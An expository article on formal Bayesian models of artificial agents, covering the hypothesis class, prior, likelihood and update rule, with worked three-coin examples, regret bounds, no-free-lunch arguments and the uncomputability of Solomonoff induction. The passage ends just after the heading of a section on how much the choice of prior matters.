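# Formal models of artificial agents: prior, likelihood, update rule and hypothesis class

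## What are the four components, and how do they work together?

A formal model of an artificial agent is a mathematical description of a system that receives observations, predicts what comes next and, in fuller versions, chooses actions. The best-known models use Bayesian probability theory. The agent starts with a set of possible descriptions of the world, gives each a numerical weight, and adjusts the weights as evidence arrives. Philosophers use the same mathematics to study scientific reasoning, and computer scientists use it to work out how well a learning machine could possibly perform. The models are idealised: they usually ignore the time and memory needed to compute the answer, and some of them could not run on any real computer. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) built a scaled-down version of the ideal agent AIXI. They treat AIXI itself as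 a definition of optimal behaviour when computation is unlimited, and as a guide to designing practical algorithms.

Four things specify the learning part of such an agent, and one can write them as a tuple (H, w, L, U).

The hypothesis class, H, is the set of hypotheses to which the agent can give any weight. A hypothesis here must be a complete rule that assigns probabilities to everything the agent might observe, given what it has observed so far. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give two examples. A fair coin is a hypothesis that assigns probability 0.5 to heads on every flip, whatever came before. A deck of cards in a known order is a hypothesis that assigns probability 1 to a particular next card, which depends on the cards already drawn, and 0 to all the others.

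The prior, w, assigns each hypothesis h a weight w(h) before any data arrive, and these weights sum to one. The likelihood, L, is the probability L(x | h) that hypothesis h gives to the data x that the agent observed. The likelihoods of different hypotheses need not sum to any fixed value, because the data stay fixed while the hypothesis varies.

U is the update rule, the function that turns old weights and new data into new weights. The standard choice is Bayes' rule, which multiplies each weight by the corresponding likelihood and then rescales so that the weights sum to one again. The resulting weights are the posterior:

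w(h | x) = w(h) · L(x | h) / ξ(x)

The denominator ξ(x) is the sum of w(h) · L(x | h) over all the hypotheses in H. Dividing by it rescales the weights. It is also the mixture, the average of the hypotheses' predictions weighted by the agent's current weights, so it is the probability the agent itself gives to the data.

### A coin with three possible biases

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and the agent does not know which. The hypothesis class H has these three members. The prior puts 1/4 on each biased coin and 1/2 on the fair one. The flips are independent, so the likelihood of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its flips. The coin then lands heads, heads, tails.

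| Bias towards heads | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.047 | 0.012 | 0.107 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.571 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.141 | 0.035 | 0.321 |

The fourth column sums to about 0.109, which is ξ(x). Dividing each entry by that total gives the posterior. To predict the next flip, the agent averages the three biases, weighted by the posterior, which gives 0.107 × 0.25 + 0.571 × 0.5 + 0.321 × 0.75, or about 0.554. Before the first flip, this average was exactly 0.5.

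The 0.75 coin fits these data best, but the fair coin has the larger posterior because its prior was twice as large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* (2015) matches each term of Bayes' rule to a truism about evidence. The likelihood measures how well a theory fits the data, and the prior measures how plausible the theory was beforehand. The denominator measures how expected the data were, so a theory that assigned high probability to otherwise surprising data gets a bigger boost than one that predicted the obvious.

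The agent reaches the same posterior if it updates after every flip. The first head changes the weights to 0.125, 0.5 and 0.375. The second changes them to 0.056, 0.444 and 0.5, making the 0.75 coin the most probable. The tail then makes the fair coin the most probable again. An agent with this class can discard the flips and keep only the current weights. Veness and colleagues note that with any finite class, the work per observation grows only in proportion to the number of hypotheses. If the class had also included a two-headed coin, that hypothesis would have gained weight after each of the first two flips, then dropped to zero after the third and stayed there.

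No coin in the class has a bias of 0.554. The agent reaches that forecast by averaging over its hypotheses. If it trusted only the most probable one, the fair coin, it would forecast 0.5. Some designs do rely on a single hypothesis. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) defines the posterior and the mixture as above, but when its agent is trying to collect reward, it plans with a single most probable hypothesis for a whole episode at a time.

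### Scoring the predictions

Log loss is the usual way to score a forecaster of this kind. For each observation, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. A forecast of 0.5 gives a loss of one bit whichever way the coin lands. A forecaster who is certain has zero loss when right and infinite loss when wrong. Losses add up over a run because the probabilities of successive observations multiply. The coin agent gave 0.5 to the first head, 0.563 to the second and 0.389 to the tail, for losses of 1, 0.83 and 1.36 bits, a total of 3.19. A forecaster certain that the coin was fair would have lost exactly 3 bits, and one certain that the probability of heads was 0.75 would have lost 2.83.

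A predictor's regret against another is its total loss minus the other's on the same data. The coin agent's regret is 0.19 bits against the fair coin and 0.36 bits against the 0.75 coin. Against the 0.25 coin it is −1.22 bits, because that hypothesis predicted worse than the mixture. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, state that the mixture's regret against any hypothesis h in the class is at most log(1/w(h)), even if an adversary picks the data. The mixture ξ(x) is a sum of nonnegative terms, one of which is w(h) · L(x | h), so ξ(x) is at least as large as that term. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives the bound.

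The coin agent's total regret is at most one bit against the fair coin and two bits against either biased coin, however long the run. Rearranging Bayes' rule shows that the regret against a hypothesis equals the logarithm of the ratio of its posterior weight to its prior weight. For example, the weight of the 0.75 coin rose from 0.25 to 0.321, so the regret against it is the base-2 logarithm of 0.321/0.25, or 0.36 bits. A hypothesis that predicts better than the mixture therefore gains weight, and because no weight can exceed one, the regret cannot exceed the logarithm of one divided by the prior weight.

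Log loss and regret both concern data already in hand. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) concerns data still to come. It is the expected extra log loss per observation from predicting with one distribution, q, when another, p, is true:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) ), with the sum running over the possible observations a

If a coin is fair but a forecaster predicts heads with probability 0.75, the forecaster loses 0.585 bits less on heads, and one bit more on tails, than someone using the true probabilities. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the average extra loss is about 0.21 bits per flip. If the coin instead lands heads with probability 0.75 and the forecaster treats it as fair, the average extra loss is about 0.19 bits. Because these two figures differ, the divergence is not a true distance, as Aslanides (2016) points out in *AIXIJS*.

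The divergence also determines how fast the agent learns. If the coin is fair, each flip shifts the odds between the fair coin and the 0.75 coin by 0.21 bits on average, in favour of the fair one. The agent starts with odds of two to one for the fair coin, and at that average rate the odds reach a thousand to one after about 43 flips. Hypotheses that make nearly the same predictions have a divergence close to zero, so separating them takes more data.

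### Changing one component at a time

The same three flips lead to different forecasts when any one of the four components changes.

| Agent | Posterior on 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | Next flip is heads |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.107, 0.571, 0.321 | 0.554 |
| H: no fair coin | 0.250, none, 0.750 | 0.625 |
| w: flat prior | 0.150, 0.400, 0.450 | 0.575 |
| L: one flip in ten misreported | 0.137, 0.543, 0.320 | 0.546 |
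| U: tempered, power 1/2 | 0.167, 0.545, 0.289 | 0.531 |

Removing the fair coin from the class and weighting the other two equally changes the forecast most. Heads, heads, tails is three times as probable under the 0.75 coin as under the 0.25 coin, and no weight can now go to a hypothesis between them. If the coin is fair, this agent cannot learn that it is.

A flat prior gives each of the three coins a probability of 1/3. The posterior is then proportional to the likelihood alone, so the best-fitting coin has the highest posterior probability, which it did not have under the original prior.

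The third change adds noise to the data the agent receives. Suppose the agent sees reports of flips, and one report in ten is wrong, with heads recorded as tails or the reverse. A coin of bias 0.75 then produces a report of heads with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7, and the other two coins do so with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3. Because the three hypotheses make more similar predictions, the same reports distinguish between them less well. The 0.546 in the table is the probability that the next flip is heads. The probability that the agent will see a report of heads is slightly lower, about 0.537, and the two are easy to confuse when reports are noisy.

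The last agent replaces Bayes' rule with a tempered update, which raises the likelihood to a power before multiplying it by the prior. With a power of 1/2, the sequence heads, heads, tails counts as one head and half a tail. A power of zero leaves the prior unchanged, and a power above one gives the data more weight than Bayes' rule does.

How far each change moves the forecast depends on the coin and the flips, so different data or a more lopsided prior could change the ranking.

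### Fewer than four choices

On the usual definitions, a designer can't choose all four components of the tuple separately, because the hypotheses determine the likelihood. If a hypothesis h is a complete probability distribution over observations (a probability measure, in the technical literature), then the likelihood L(x | h) is h(x), the probability that h assigns to x. Rathmanner and Hutter explicitly equate the two. Under this definition, the agent with unreliable reports differs from the original in its hypotheses, not in a separate likelihood. Its class contains three hypotheses about reports, with probabilities of heads of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

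A separate L is still useful when the hypotheses are incomplete. "The coin is biased" covers both the 0.25 coin and the 0.75 coin, so it gives no definite probability to heads, heads, tails until someone assigns weights to the two coins. Equal weights give 0.094, while putting all the weight on the 0.75 coin gives 0.141. Rathmanner and Hutter call such statements partial hypotheses and warn that the formula for complete hypotheses does not apply to them. "All ravens are black" is another of their examples, and most hypotheses that people state in practice are also partial.

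An agent can also be uncertain about the likelihood. Halpern and Pucella (2014), in *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods*, observe that earlier formalisations of evidence gave each hypothesis exactly one likelihood function, and they extend the framework to an agent that is unsure which of several applies. For example, an agent may know that the reports are sometimes wrong but not how often. One could instead include this uncertainty in H by making each combination of bias and error rate a separate hypothesis, but this makes the class larger and requires a prior over error rates.

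The class and the prior also overlap. A hypothesis with zero prior weight adds nothing to the mixture, and no data can raise its weight above zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood is zero. Rathmanner and Hutter therefore drop such hypotheses and assume that every remaining weight is positive. The prior then determines the class, which is the set of hypotheses with non-zero weight. Removing the fair coin from H, the largest change in the table, is equivalent to setting its prior weight to zero.

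The mixture ξ is a complete rule for assigning probabilities to observations, so it can itself be a hypothesis. An agent with ξ as its only hypothesis would forecast every flip exactly as the three-coin agent does. It would not learn by adjusting weights, since its only weight stays at 1, but its forecasts would still change with the data. The division into hypotheses and weights is therefore part of how the agent is described, and different divisions can produce the same forecasts.

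Most of the literature treats the remaining component, the update rule, as settled. For Veness and colleagues, a Bayesian agent has to choose a hypothesis class, assign the initial weights, and then apply Bayes' rule as experience comes in. Ebtekar and colleagues contrast Bayesian and frequentist statistics by when the scientist supplies guidance. A frequentist does so along the way, by proposing one hypothesis after another for testing, while a Bayesian supplies it all at the start, through the prior, and afterwards only applies the rule. They suggest that Bayesian methods may have been popular in AI research partly because a procedure that needs no further human judgement is easy to automate.

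### Where the model comes from

One source of the model is the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which considers preferences between acts whose results depend on an unknown state of the world. Savage proved that a person whose preferences satisfy a list of postulates behaves as if assigning subjective probabilities to events, in keeping with the ordinary laws of probability, and maximising the expected value of a utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is. Not everyone accepted the postulates. *Generalized Qualitative Probability*, a later paper that weakens some of them, notes that Abraham Wald had already defended a maximin strategy, which ranks acts by their worst outcome and is incompatible with maximising expected utility. Savage's theorem also does not specify which hypotheses to consider or how to weigh them initially.

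Ten years later, Ray Solomonoff proposed an answer to that question in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964). He treated induction as the problem of extending a very long sequence of symbols, and held that almost all inductive problems fit this form. One of the paper's four models is equivalent to a Bayesian model whose prior probabilities depend on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print the sequence. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program. The paper had few rigorous results and relied on heuristic arguments for the equivalence of three of its four models. In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter describes the original idea as a weighted average over deterministic programs, with lower weights for longer ones. He credits Leonid Levin with the closely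 related version that averages over all semi-computable probability distributions, roughly those that a program can approximate increasingly well from below.

From 2000 onwards, Hutter combined Solomonoff's method of prediction with decision theory to define a family of ideal agents, the most famous of which is AIXI. Aslanides, whose thesis presents software versions of these agents, writes that their Bayesian induction is "parameter free up to a choice of model class" and prior. This applies only to learning, and to act, the agents also need rewards and a rule for weighting later rewards.

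Strictly speaking, the tuple (H, w, L, U) describes a predictor, because it includes neither preferences nor a way of choosing actions. The coin agent gives heads a probability of 0.554, but it has no preference about how the coin lands and no means of affecting it. Whether it should accept a bet on heads depends on the stakes, which are not part of any of the four components. Yudkowsky's *Standard agent properties* lists what an agent has beyond a probabilistic model and a way of updating it: preferences that a utility function can turn into numbers, and a habit of choosing actions by their expected consequences. The preferences have to be numerical because the agent must multiply the probability of each outcome by its value, and a ranking alone doesn't provide those values.

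## What must the hypothesis class contain for learning to be possible?

An agent can never learn that a coin is fair if its hypothesis class lacks the fair coin. Including every conceivable hypothesis with equal weight would prevent such omissions, but the agent would then learn nothing.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove this by counting. Their example uses functions that assign to each whole number from 0 to 18 a number in the same range. Suppose the agent has seen that the function takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Sixteen inputs remain, with 19 possible outputs each, so 19¹⁶ functions fit the data. For each of the 19 possible values at input 0, exactly 19¹⁵ of these functions give that value. If the prior weights were equal, Bayes' rule removes the functions that disagree with the data and leaves the rest equally weighted. The agent therefore gives each possible value at input 0 a probability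 of 1/19, as it did before it saw any data. After seeing fifteen more values, it would still give each possible value at the one remaining input a probability of 1/19.

This is a simple no-free-lunch theorem, one of a family of results showing that no method beats guessing when performance is averaged over all possible functions. Non-Bayesian methods do no better. A statistician could randomly draw a function that fits the data, test it on held-out points, and redraw until one passes, but its values at all other points would still be arbitrary.

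The same thing happens with sequences. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) considers a machine that copies its input to its output. Given random bits, it can print any sequence, and it prints a run of n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Used as a predictor, it still assigns probability 1/2 to the next bit being zero after a million zeros.

An agent with an infinite list of hypotheses has to give some of them more weight than others, because equal positive weights would add up to infinity and weights of zero would add up to zero.

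### Small classes and large ones

Most people would guess that the function in the example is f(x) = x, which gives 0 at input 0. Ebtekar and colleagues contrast it with x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), using arithmetic modulo 19, where only the remainder after division by 19 counts. This function also fits the data, because the product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, but it gives 9 at input 0. They then compare three hypothesis classes. The table adds what an agent with equal weights on each class would believe after the three observations.

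| Class | Members | Members that fit | Forecast at input 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: ax + b | 361 | 1 | 0, with certainty |
| Cubic: all polynomials up to degree 3 | 130,321 | 19 | 1/19 for each value |
| Tailored: x³ − 4x² + ax + b | 361 | 1 | 9, with certainty |

The 19 cubics that fit all have the form x + c(x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), and each choice of c gives a different value at 0. After three observations, the agent with the cubic class can rule out no more values at 0 than the agent whose class contains every function. A fourth observation leaves the cubic agent with a single cubic. Larger classes need more data before they support any forecast, and a learner that picks one fitting member too early risks overfitting, which means that its choice matches the data it has seen but fails on the rest.

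Small classes carry the opposite risk, underfitting, in which no member matches the truth well. If the true function is x, no member of the tailored class agrees with it at more than three of the 19 inputs, because their difference is a cubic, and a cubic modulo a prime has at most three zeros. The linear class does equally badly if the other function is true. The two classes are the same size, so they protect equally well against overfitting. Learning theory supports using a small class but doesn't determine which one.

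The tailored class looks like cheating because its first two terms come from a function built to fit the data. Ebtekar and colleagues admit this, but point out that the situation is symmetrical without a prior preference for lines. A general rule favouring low-degree polynomials would not solve the problem, because they fit some easily described functions very badly, such as the step function that equals 0 for inputs up to 9 and 10 for larger inputs.

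Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the past success of lines is no reason to favor them, because the same count applies one level up. They treat each past task as a single observation, whose input is the number of the task and whose output is a whole function. Among all the ways the list of tasks could continue, every possible next function then occurs equally often. They illustrate this with an infinite, evolving population of creatures, each born with one of the functions, where a wrong answer is fatal. The tests on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If the initial population contained all functions equally, only one survivor in 19 gets through a new test on day four. Selection here corresponds to Bayes' rule, and the initial population to the prior. They suggest that real evolution did better because molecules form simple computing machines more readily than complicated ones, so the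 starting population was already uneven.

The counting argument rules out any justification of learning that relies on data alone. It does not make successful learning unlikely in the actual world, because nothing suggests that all possible functions are equally likely to occur there.

### When the truth is in the class

Once the class is fixed and contains the truth, the guarantees are strong. The simplest are for deterministic hypotheses, which each predict a single sequence. Hutter's *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) starts with a learner that predicts with the first hypothesis on a list that the data have not contradicted. If the true hypothesis is number m on the list, the learner makes at most m − 1 errors, since every error eliminates at least one hypothesis ahead of it. A learner that follows the majority vote of the remaining hypotheses learns much faster. With binary observations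 and a finite class, every error eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses, so a learner with a million hypotheses makes at most 19 errors. Weighted votes extend the method to infinite lists. If hypothesis i has weight 1/(i + 1)², the number of errors grows only with the logarithm of m.

A learner can fail even when its class contains the true hypothesis, if it tries the hypotheses in a bad order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) discusses the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. Either all emeralds are green, or they are "grue" for some date t, meaning that those examined before t are green and the rest are blue. A learner that expects green until a blue emerald turns up, and blue afterwards, makes at most one error, whichever hypothesis is true. Another learner always expects the next emerald to be the first blue one, so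 if all emeralds are green, it is always wrong. Both consider the same hypotheses, but the second never gets to "all emeralds are green" because there is always another grue hypothesis to try first. The entry adds that this result depends on which colour sequences are possible, and that for some other sets of colour predicates the same analysis favours the grue prediction.

Probabilistic hypotheses are harder, because data rarely refute them outright. Any finite sequence of heads and tails is possible whether a coin's bias is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The central result covers a mixture ξ that puts positive weight on every hypothesis in a countable class, meaning one whose members can be put in a list. If the true hypothesis μ is in the class, then with probability one according to μ, the mixture's forecasts converge to those of μ. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) derives this from a 1962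 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. The theorem requires the mixture to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under μ. The mixture meets this condition because the probability it gives an event is at least w(μ) times the probability under μ, where w(μ) is the weight on μ.

By the theorem, the two sets of probabilities converge for all future events, however distant, and not only for the next observation. Probabilists call this merging. If two agents assign different positive weights to the hypotheses in the same class, the probabilities of both merge with the true ones, and therefore with each other. This is what Bayesians mean when they say that evidence washes out differences of opinion.

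The mixture's expected regret against μ is the sum of the expected KL divergences at each step, and that sum is at most log(1/w(μ)), even over an infinite run. This limits the total error, so the divergences must shrink towards zero, but the bound does not determine the step by which they will be small.

Merging is guaranteed only with probability one. A fair coin could land heads forever, and the three-coin agent would then become certain that it had the 0.75 coin. Merging also doesn't require the agent to identify the true hypothesis. Suppose one hypothesis is that the coin is fair, and another is that the first flip is certain to be heads and the rest are fair. After a first head, both hypotheses make the same forecasts, so the ratio of their weights never changes again. The agent also gets no signal when it has found the right answer. The Stanford entry quotes William James's remark that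 "no bell tolls" when science has done so.

Positive weight on the truth also matters. An agent might spread its prior smoothly over all coin biases between 0 and 1, so that no single bias has positive weight. Its forecasts for the next flip still converge to the true bias. But if the coin is fair, the long-run share of heads is exactly one half with probability one, and the agent always gives that event probability zero, so full merging fails.

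### Every computable hypothesis

These results suggest making the class as large as possible while keeping it countable. The set of all probability distributions over infinite sequences is uncountable, so it is too large. A distribution is computable if some program can calculate the probability of any finite sequence to any desired precision. The computable distributions are countable because every program is a finite string of symbols. They include fixed sequences such as the binary digits of π, coins with any computable bias, and every scientific model that anyone has turned into a working program.

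Sterkenburg distinguishes two arguments for this class. The first assumes that a computable process generates the data, in which case the mixture converges to the truth. He finds that assumption hard to evaluate, and cites the statistician Mark Schervish's quip that nature, as far as he knows, is not subject to the same computability restrictions as statisticians. The second argument makes no assumption about nature. Any prediction method that people can use is a program, and the mixture has bounded regret against every program in its class, whatever the data. Sterkenburg compares this to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which tried to show that induction succeeds whenever any method can. But the comparison works only if the mixture is also a usable method, which means it must be computable.

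It can't be. Hilary Putnam published the essential argument in 1963 as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal inductive logic. Sterkenburg's simplified version goes as follows.

1. Suppose that some computable predictor succeeds on every computable binary sequence, so that the probability it gives to the correct next bit tends to one.
2. Run the predictor before any data have arrived, and write down a bit to which it gives probability 1/2 or less. At least one of the two bits qualifies.
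3. Run it again on what has been written so far, write down another such bit, and continue in this way.
4. These instructions, with the predictor's code inside them, are themselves a program, so the resulting sequence is computable.
5. The predictor never gave any bit of this sequence a probability above 1/2, so it does not succeed on it, which contradicts the first step.

The three-coin agent shows how simple the defeating sequence can be. Its first forecast is 0.5 for heads, and if ties go to heads, the first flip is heads. The agent now considers heads more likely, so the second flip is tails. That returns the forecast to 0.5, and the construction produces heads, tails, heads, tails forever. The agent loses at least one bit on every flip of this easily recognized pattern. A designer can add strict alternation to the class as a fourth hypothesis, but the enlarged agent is still computable,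 so the same construction produces a different sequence that defeats it. Ebtekar and colleagues note that adding such hypotheses systematically also makes the computation much slower.

The mixture over all computable distributions succeeds on every computable sequence, so it can't be computable. To calculate it, a program would need a list of exactly those programs that define a probability distribution. No program can produce this list, because some programs run forever without giving an answer, and Alan Turing proved that no program can decide for every program whether it will stop (the halting problem).

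### Programs that fall silent

Solomonoff and Levin's way round this is to let the unreliable programs in. Their framework uses monotone machines, which read a stream of input bits and write a stream of output bits that they can never erase. Feed such a machine with fair coin flips, and the probability that its output begins with x defines a number ν(x). On some inputs the machine may stop printing, so part of the probability goes missing:

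ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x)

A function with this property is a semimeasure if its value for the empty sequence is at most one. Suppose a machine prints a 1 and then reads one input bit. If the bit is 0, it keeps printing 1s forever, and if the bit is 1, it prints nothing more. Then ν(1) = 1, but ν(11) = 1/2 and ν(10) = 0, because with probability 1/2 the machine stops after the first 1.

A program can list all monotone machines because it doesn't have to check which of them will keep printing. The semimeasures these machines define make up the hypothesis class of Solomonoff induction. Their mixture, usually written M, gives more weight to shorter programs, and M(x) is the probability that a universal monotone machine fed with random bits prints something that begins with x. M is itself a member of the class. Putnam's construction doesn't work against the class as a whole, because it requires a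 prediction at every step and a program that has stopped printing never produces one.

Members of this class are lower semicomputable, which means that a program can approximate their values from below. To estimate M(x), the program simulates the universal machine on more and more inputs for longer and longer, and adds the weight of each input once the machine's output on it begins with x. The running total never decreases, and it converges to M(x).

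The forecast probability that the next bit is 1, however, is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and the estimates of both numbers rise as the simulation goes on. Suppose that at some stage they are 0.02 and 0.03, which makes the forecast about 0.67. If the simulation later finds a short program that prints x followed by 0, the denominator might rise to 0.08, and the forecast would drop to 0.25. The forecast does converge, but the user can never know how close it is to its limit. Mathematicians call such a quantity limit-computable.

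Sterkenburg proves that nothing better is possible, a result he credits to Leike and Hutter (2015). If a program could approximate the forecasts themselves from below, we could use it to build a sequence. We write 1s until the program shows that the forecast for another 1 has passed 1/2, which must happen eventually because an endless run of 1s is computable and M succeeds on it. We then write a 0, return to 1s until the forecast passes 1/2 again, write another 0, and so on. The resulting sequence is computable, yet M gives a probability below 1/2 to infinitely many of its bits, which contradicts M's success on computable sequences. The approximation must be from below so that an estimate above 1/2 guarantees that the true forecast is above 1/2 too.

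Anyone using M would have to stop the calculation at some point and make a forecast. If the stopping rule is computable, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

### Is Solomonoff induction still an ideal?

Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method. Such a method should be computable and should learn every computable pattern, and he argues that Solomonoff's class could as well be said to fail both demands as to be the best compromise between them. If computability no longer matters, the plain mixture over computable distributions is simpler, and its forecasts are true probabilities that sum to one. Allowing stronger machines does not help either, because the diagonal argument applies again at every higher level of computability.

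Defenders of Solomonoff induction agree that nobody can run it, but they value it as a standard. Rathmanner and Hutter call it a gold standard for inductive reasoning. Young takes a similar view but notes that the original theory describes prediction along one sequence and barely covers learning from a dataset of many. He puts a second layer of weights over all the universal machines, so that the data can shift weight between them. He proves that this yields exactly the Solomonoff predictors, so the extra layer does not enlarge the class, though it describes training more naturally.

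Ebtekar and colleagues offer the most developed defence. They give up the search for an absolute notion of simplicity and start from the information an observer can access, such as its own memory or everything on the web. When Solomonoff induction has access to this information, its regret against any rival predictor is at most the information about the data that the rival's code contains and the observer lacks, plus a constant that depends on the universal machine. A program containing next year's sports results would predict them perfectly, but nobody can write it now. For every data sequence, the bound guarantees that no rival without such inside knowledge will do much better, though the forecasts may still be inaccurate.

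Sterkenburg doubts that the ideal of Solomonoff induction gives much guidance. Every computable predictor approximates it for some choice of universal machine and some time limit, and none keeps the guarantee that made the ideal attractive. There are also infinitely many Solomonoff predictors, and for any two of them there are sequences on which their forecasts never come to agree. He therefore thinks the advice to approximate the ideal amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible.

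The two sides hardly differ on the mathematics. The bound of Ebtekar and colleagues concerns a learner with unlimited computation, and they do not analyze the trade-off between time and data. The bound therefore cannot rank two programs that can actually run, but it is still a useful benchmark for how much any method could gain from the same information. Sterkenburg's conclusion still applies to agents that can run. Their hypothesis classes leave out some computable patterns, and the designer has to decide which.

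### Adding hypotheses later

A designer can put off part of that decision by letting the class grow. Ebtekar and colleagues expect that any realistic attempt to approximate Solomonoff induction would keep finding new candidate programs, so a learner with limited resources has to take on its assumptions gradually. Bayes' rule only moves weight among hypotheses that already have some, so *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) concludes that updating alone cannot supply new hypotheses, but that a larger system that includes updating may well do so.

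Sunehag and Hutter's *Learning Agents with Evolving Hypothesis Classes* (2013) describes one such system. The agent keeps a small set of explicit laws, each predicting some features of what follows an action, and discards a law when experience contradicts it. New laws come from a sampling process, which stands in for a distribution over all possible laws. Ideally, the probability that the process suggests a law is the probability that the law is true given the history so far, multiplied by the probability that anyone would think of it. The second probability is 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of the shortest program that produces the law from those already suggested. Variations on a familiar law are therefore more likely to be suggested than entirely new laws.

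In their deterministic setting, every wrong prediction refutes at least one law, so the number of laws introduced before the agent has the true ones limits how many errors it can make. Sunehag and Hutter use the model to answer the philosopher Kyle Stanford's question of whether it is rational to believe a theory only because nobody has thought of the alternatives. They concede that science falls short of full Bayesian rationality, but think it is enough that evidence for an alternative makes scientists more likely to suggest it, that scientists then test it against the data, and that their experiments eventually expose false theories. The agent still can't learn a true law that the sampling process never produces.

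An agent must give each new hypothesis a weight. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, study this for a decision maker who becomes aware of new possibilities. In their model, a state of the world specifies the consequence of every available act. Two acts with two possible consequences give four states, and discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. Syphilis was a newly discovered consequence for Europeans. Discovering a new act, such as setting off a nuclear chain reaction, also adds states. In other cases, people discover a link that they had thought impossible or never considered. Their example is French doctors in Panama, who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, without realising that the mosquitoes breeding there carried yellow fever.

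Karni and Vierø derive from axioms about preferences a rule that shifts probability to the new states from the old ones in proportion, so the old ones keep their ratios. If the new possibility gets weight δ, every old weight is multiplied by 1 − δ. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) point out in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* that ordinary conditioning on the old states then restores the old probabilities exactly, which explains the name "reverse Bayesianism". They also stress that the rule does not determine δ.

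After the three-coin agent sees heads, heads, tails, somebody suggests that the coin will repeat those three results forever. The table gives three ways the agent could add this hypothesis.

| Treatment of the new hypothesis | Weights on 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | Weight on the pattern | Next flip is heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the class | 0.107, 0.571, 0.321 | none | 0.554 |
| Weight 0.1 now | 0.096, 0.514, 0.289 | 0.100 | 0.598 |
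| Prior 0.1, then update on the three flips | 0.053, 0.283, 0.159 | 0.504 | 0.779 |
| Prior 0.1 shared among all eight three-flip patterns, then update | 0.095, 0.507, 0.285 | 0.113 | 0.604 |

All three treatments keep the ratios among the coins, so reverse Bayesianism permits them all. The second follows what the statistician Dennis Lindley called extending the conversation. As *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) describes it, the researcher adds a model, gives it a prior, and computes its posterior on the data already in hand. Here the pattern gains probability by fitting the same flips that suggested it, much as the tailored class of polynomials got its terms from the observations. The last treatment corrects for this by dividing the prior among all eight possible patterns, since any three flips would have suggested one of them. The flips eliminate seven, and the remaining pattern's posterior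 is only slightly above 0.1, the combined prior of all eight.

Even the preservation of ratios is disputed. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson ask whether the conservatism of Bayesian updating extends to new concepts. An abstract of their work published by Stockholm University calls the ratio rule "not generally fitting" and defends a more restricted one. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, discusses counterexamples by Anna Mahtani and argues that the agent must first settle how its old propositions carry over into the enlarged set of possibilities. The coin example shows why. If the pattern gets a weight of 0.1, the ratio of the probability of "the next flip is heads" to that of "this is the 0.75 coin" rises from 1.72 to 2.07, because the pattern also predicts heads. The rule holds only if "heads" still means heads from one of the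 three original coins. Schipper (2025) raises a different difficulty. An agent that is slightly unsure of its prior may replace it when it becomes aware of something new, which also changes its old ratios.

An agent might also prepare for surprises. Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover consequences they cannot yet describe, and who assign such discoveries a probability and a value. In the tuple (H, w, L, U), this would mean reserving some weight for "something else". That is only a partial hypothesis, so Bayes' rule cannot update its weight until someone specifies what it predicts.

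Expanding the hypothesis class also brings back the danger of overfitting. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) gives the example of a learner that classifies points with polynomials and raises the permitted degree by one whenever doing so improves its score. Each class contains the one before it, and a cap on the degree limits how large the final class can get. In the 19-point example, polynomials of degree up to 18 already include every function. A learner that reached that degree and weighted them all equally would again assign probability 1/19 to each possible value at an unseen point.

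Some current AI systems for scientific research separate the two kinds of change. The agent in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) revises its degrees of belief in the hypotheses it has already explored, and separately tracks promising directions for new ones. It checks each new hypothesis against all the evidence collected so far. It revises its beliefs using labels that describe how each observation bears on each hypothesis, so its own judgement replaces an explicit likelihood.

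## How much does the choice of prior matter?

A poor choice of prior weights does limited harm to an agent that only watches and predicts. Its regret against a hypothesis h with prior weight w(h) is never more than −log w(h). This follows from a property called dominance: the agent's mixture of hypotheses always gives the data at least w(h) times the probability that h gives them. The bound holds even if h is false or the observations depend on one another, and it does not grow with the amount of data.

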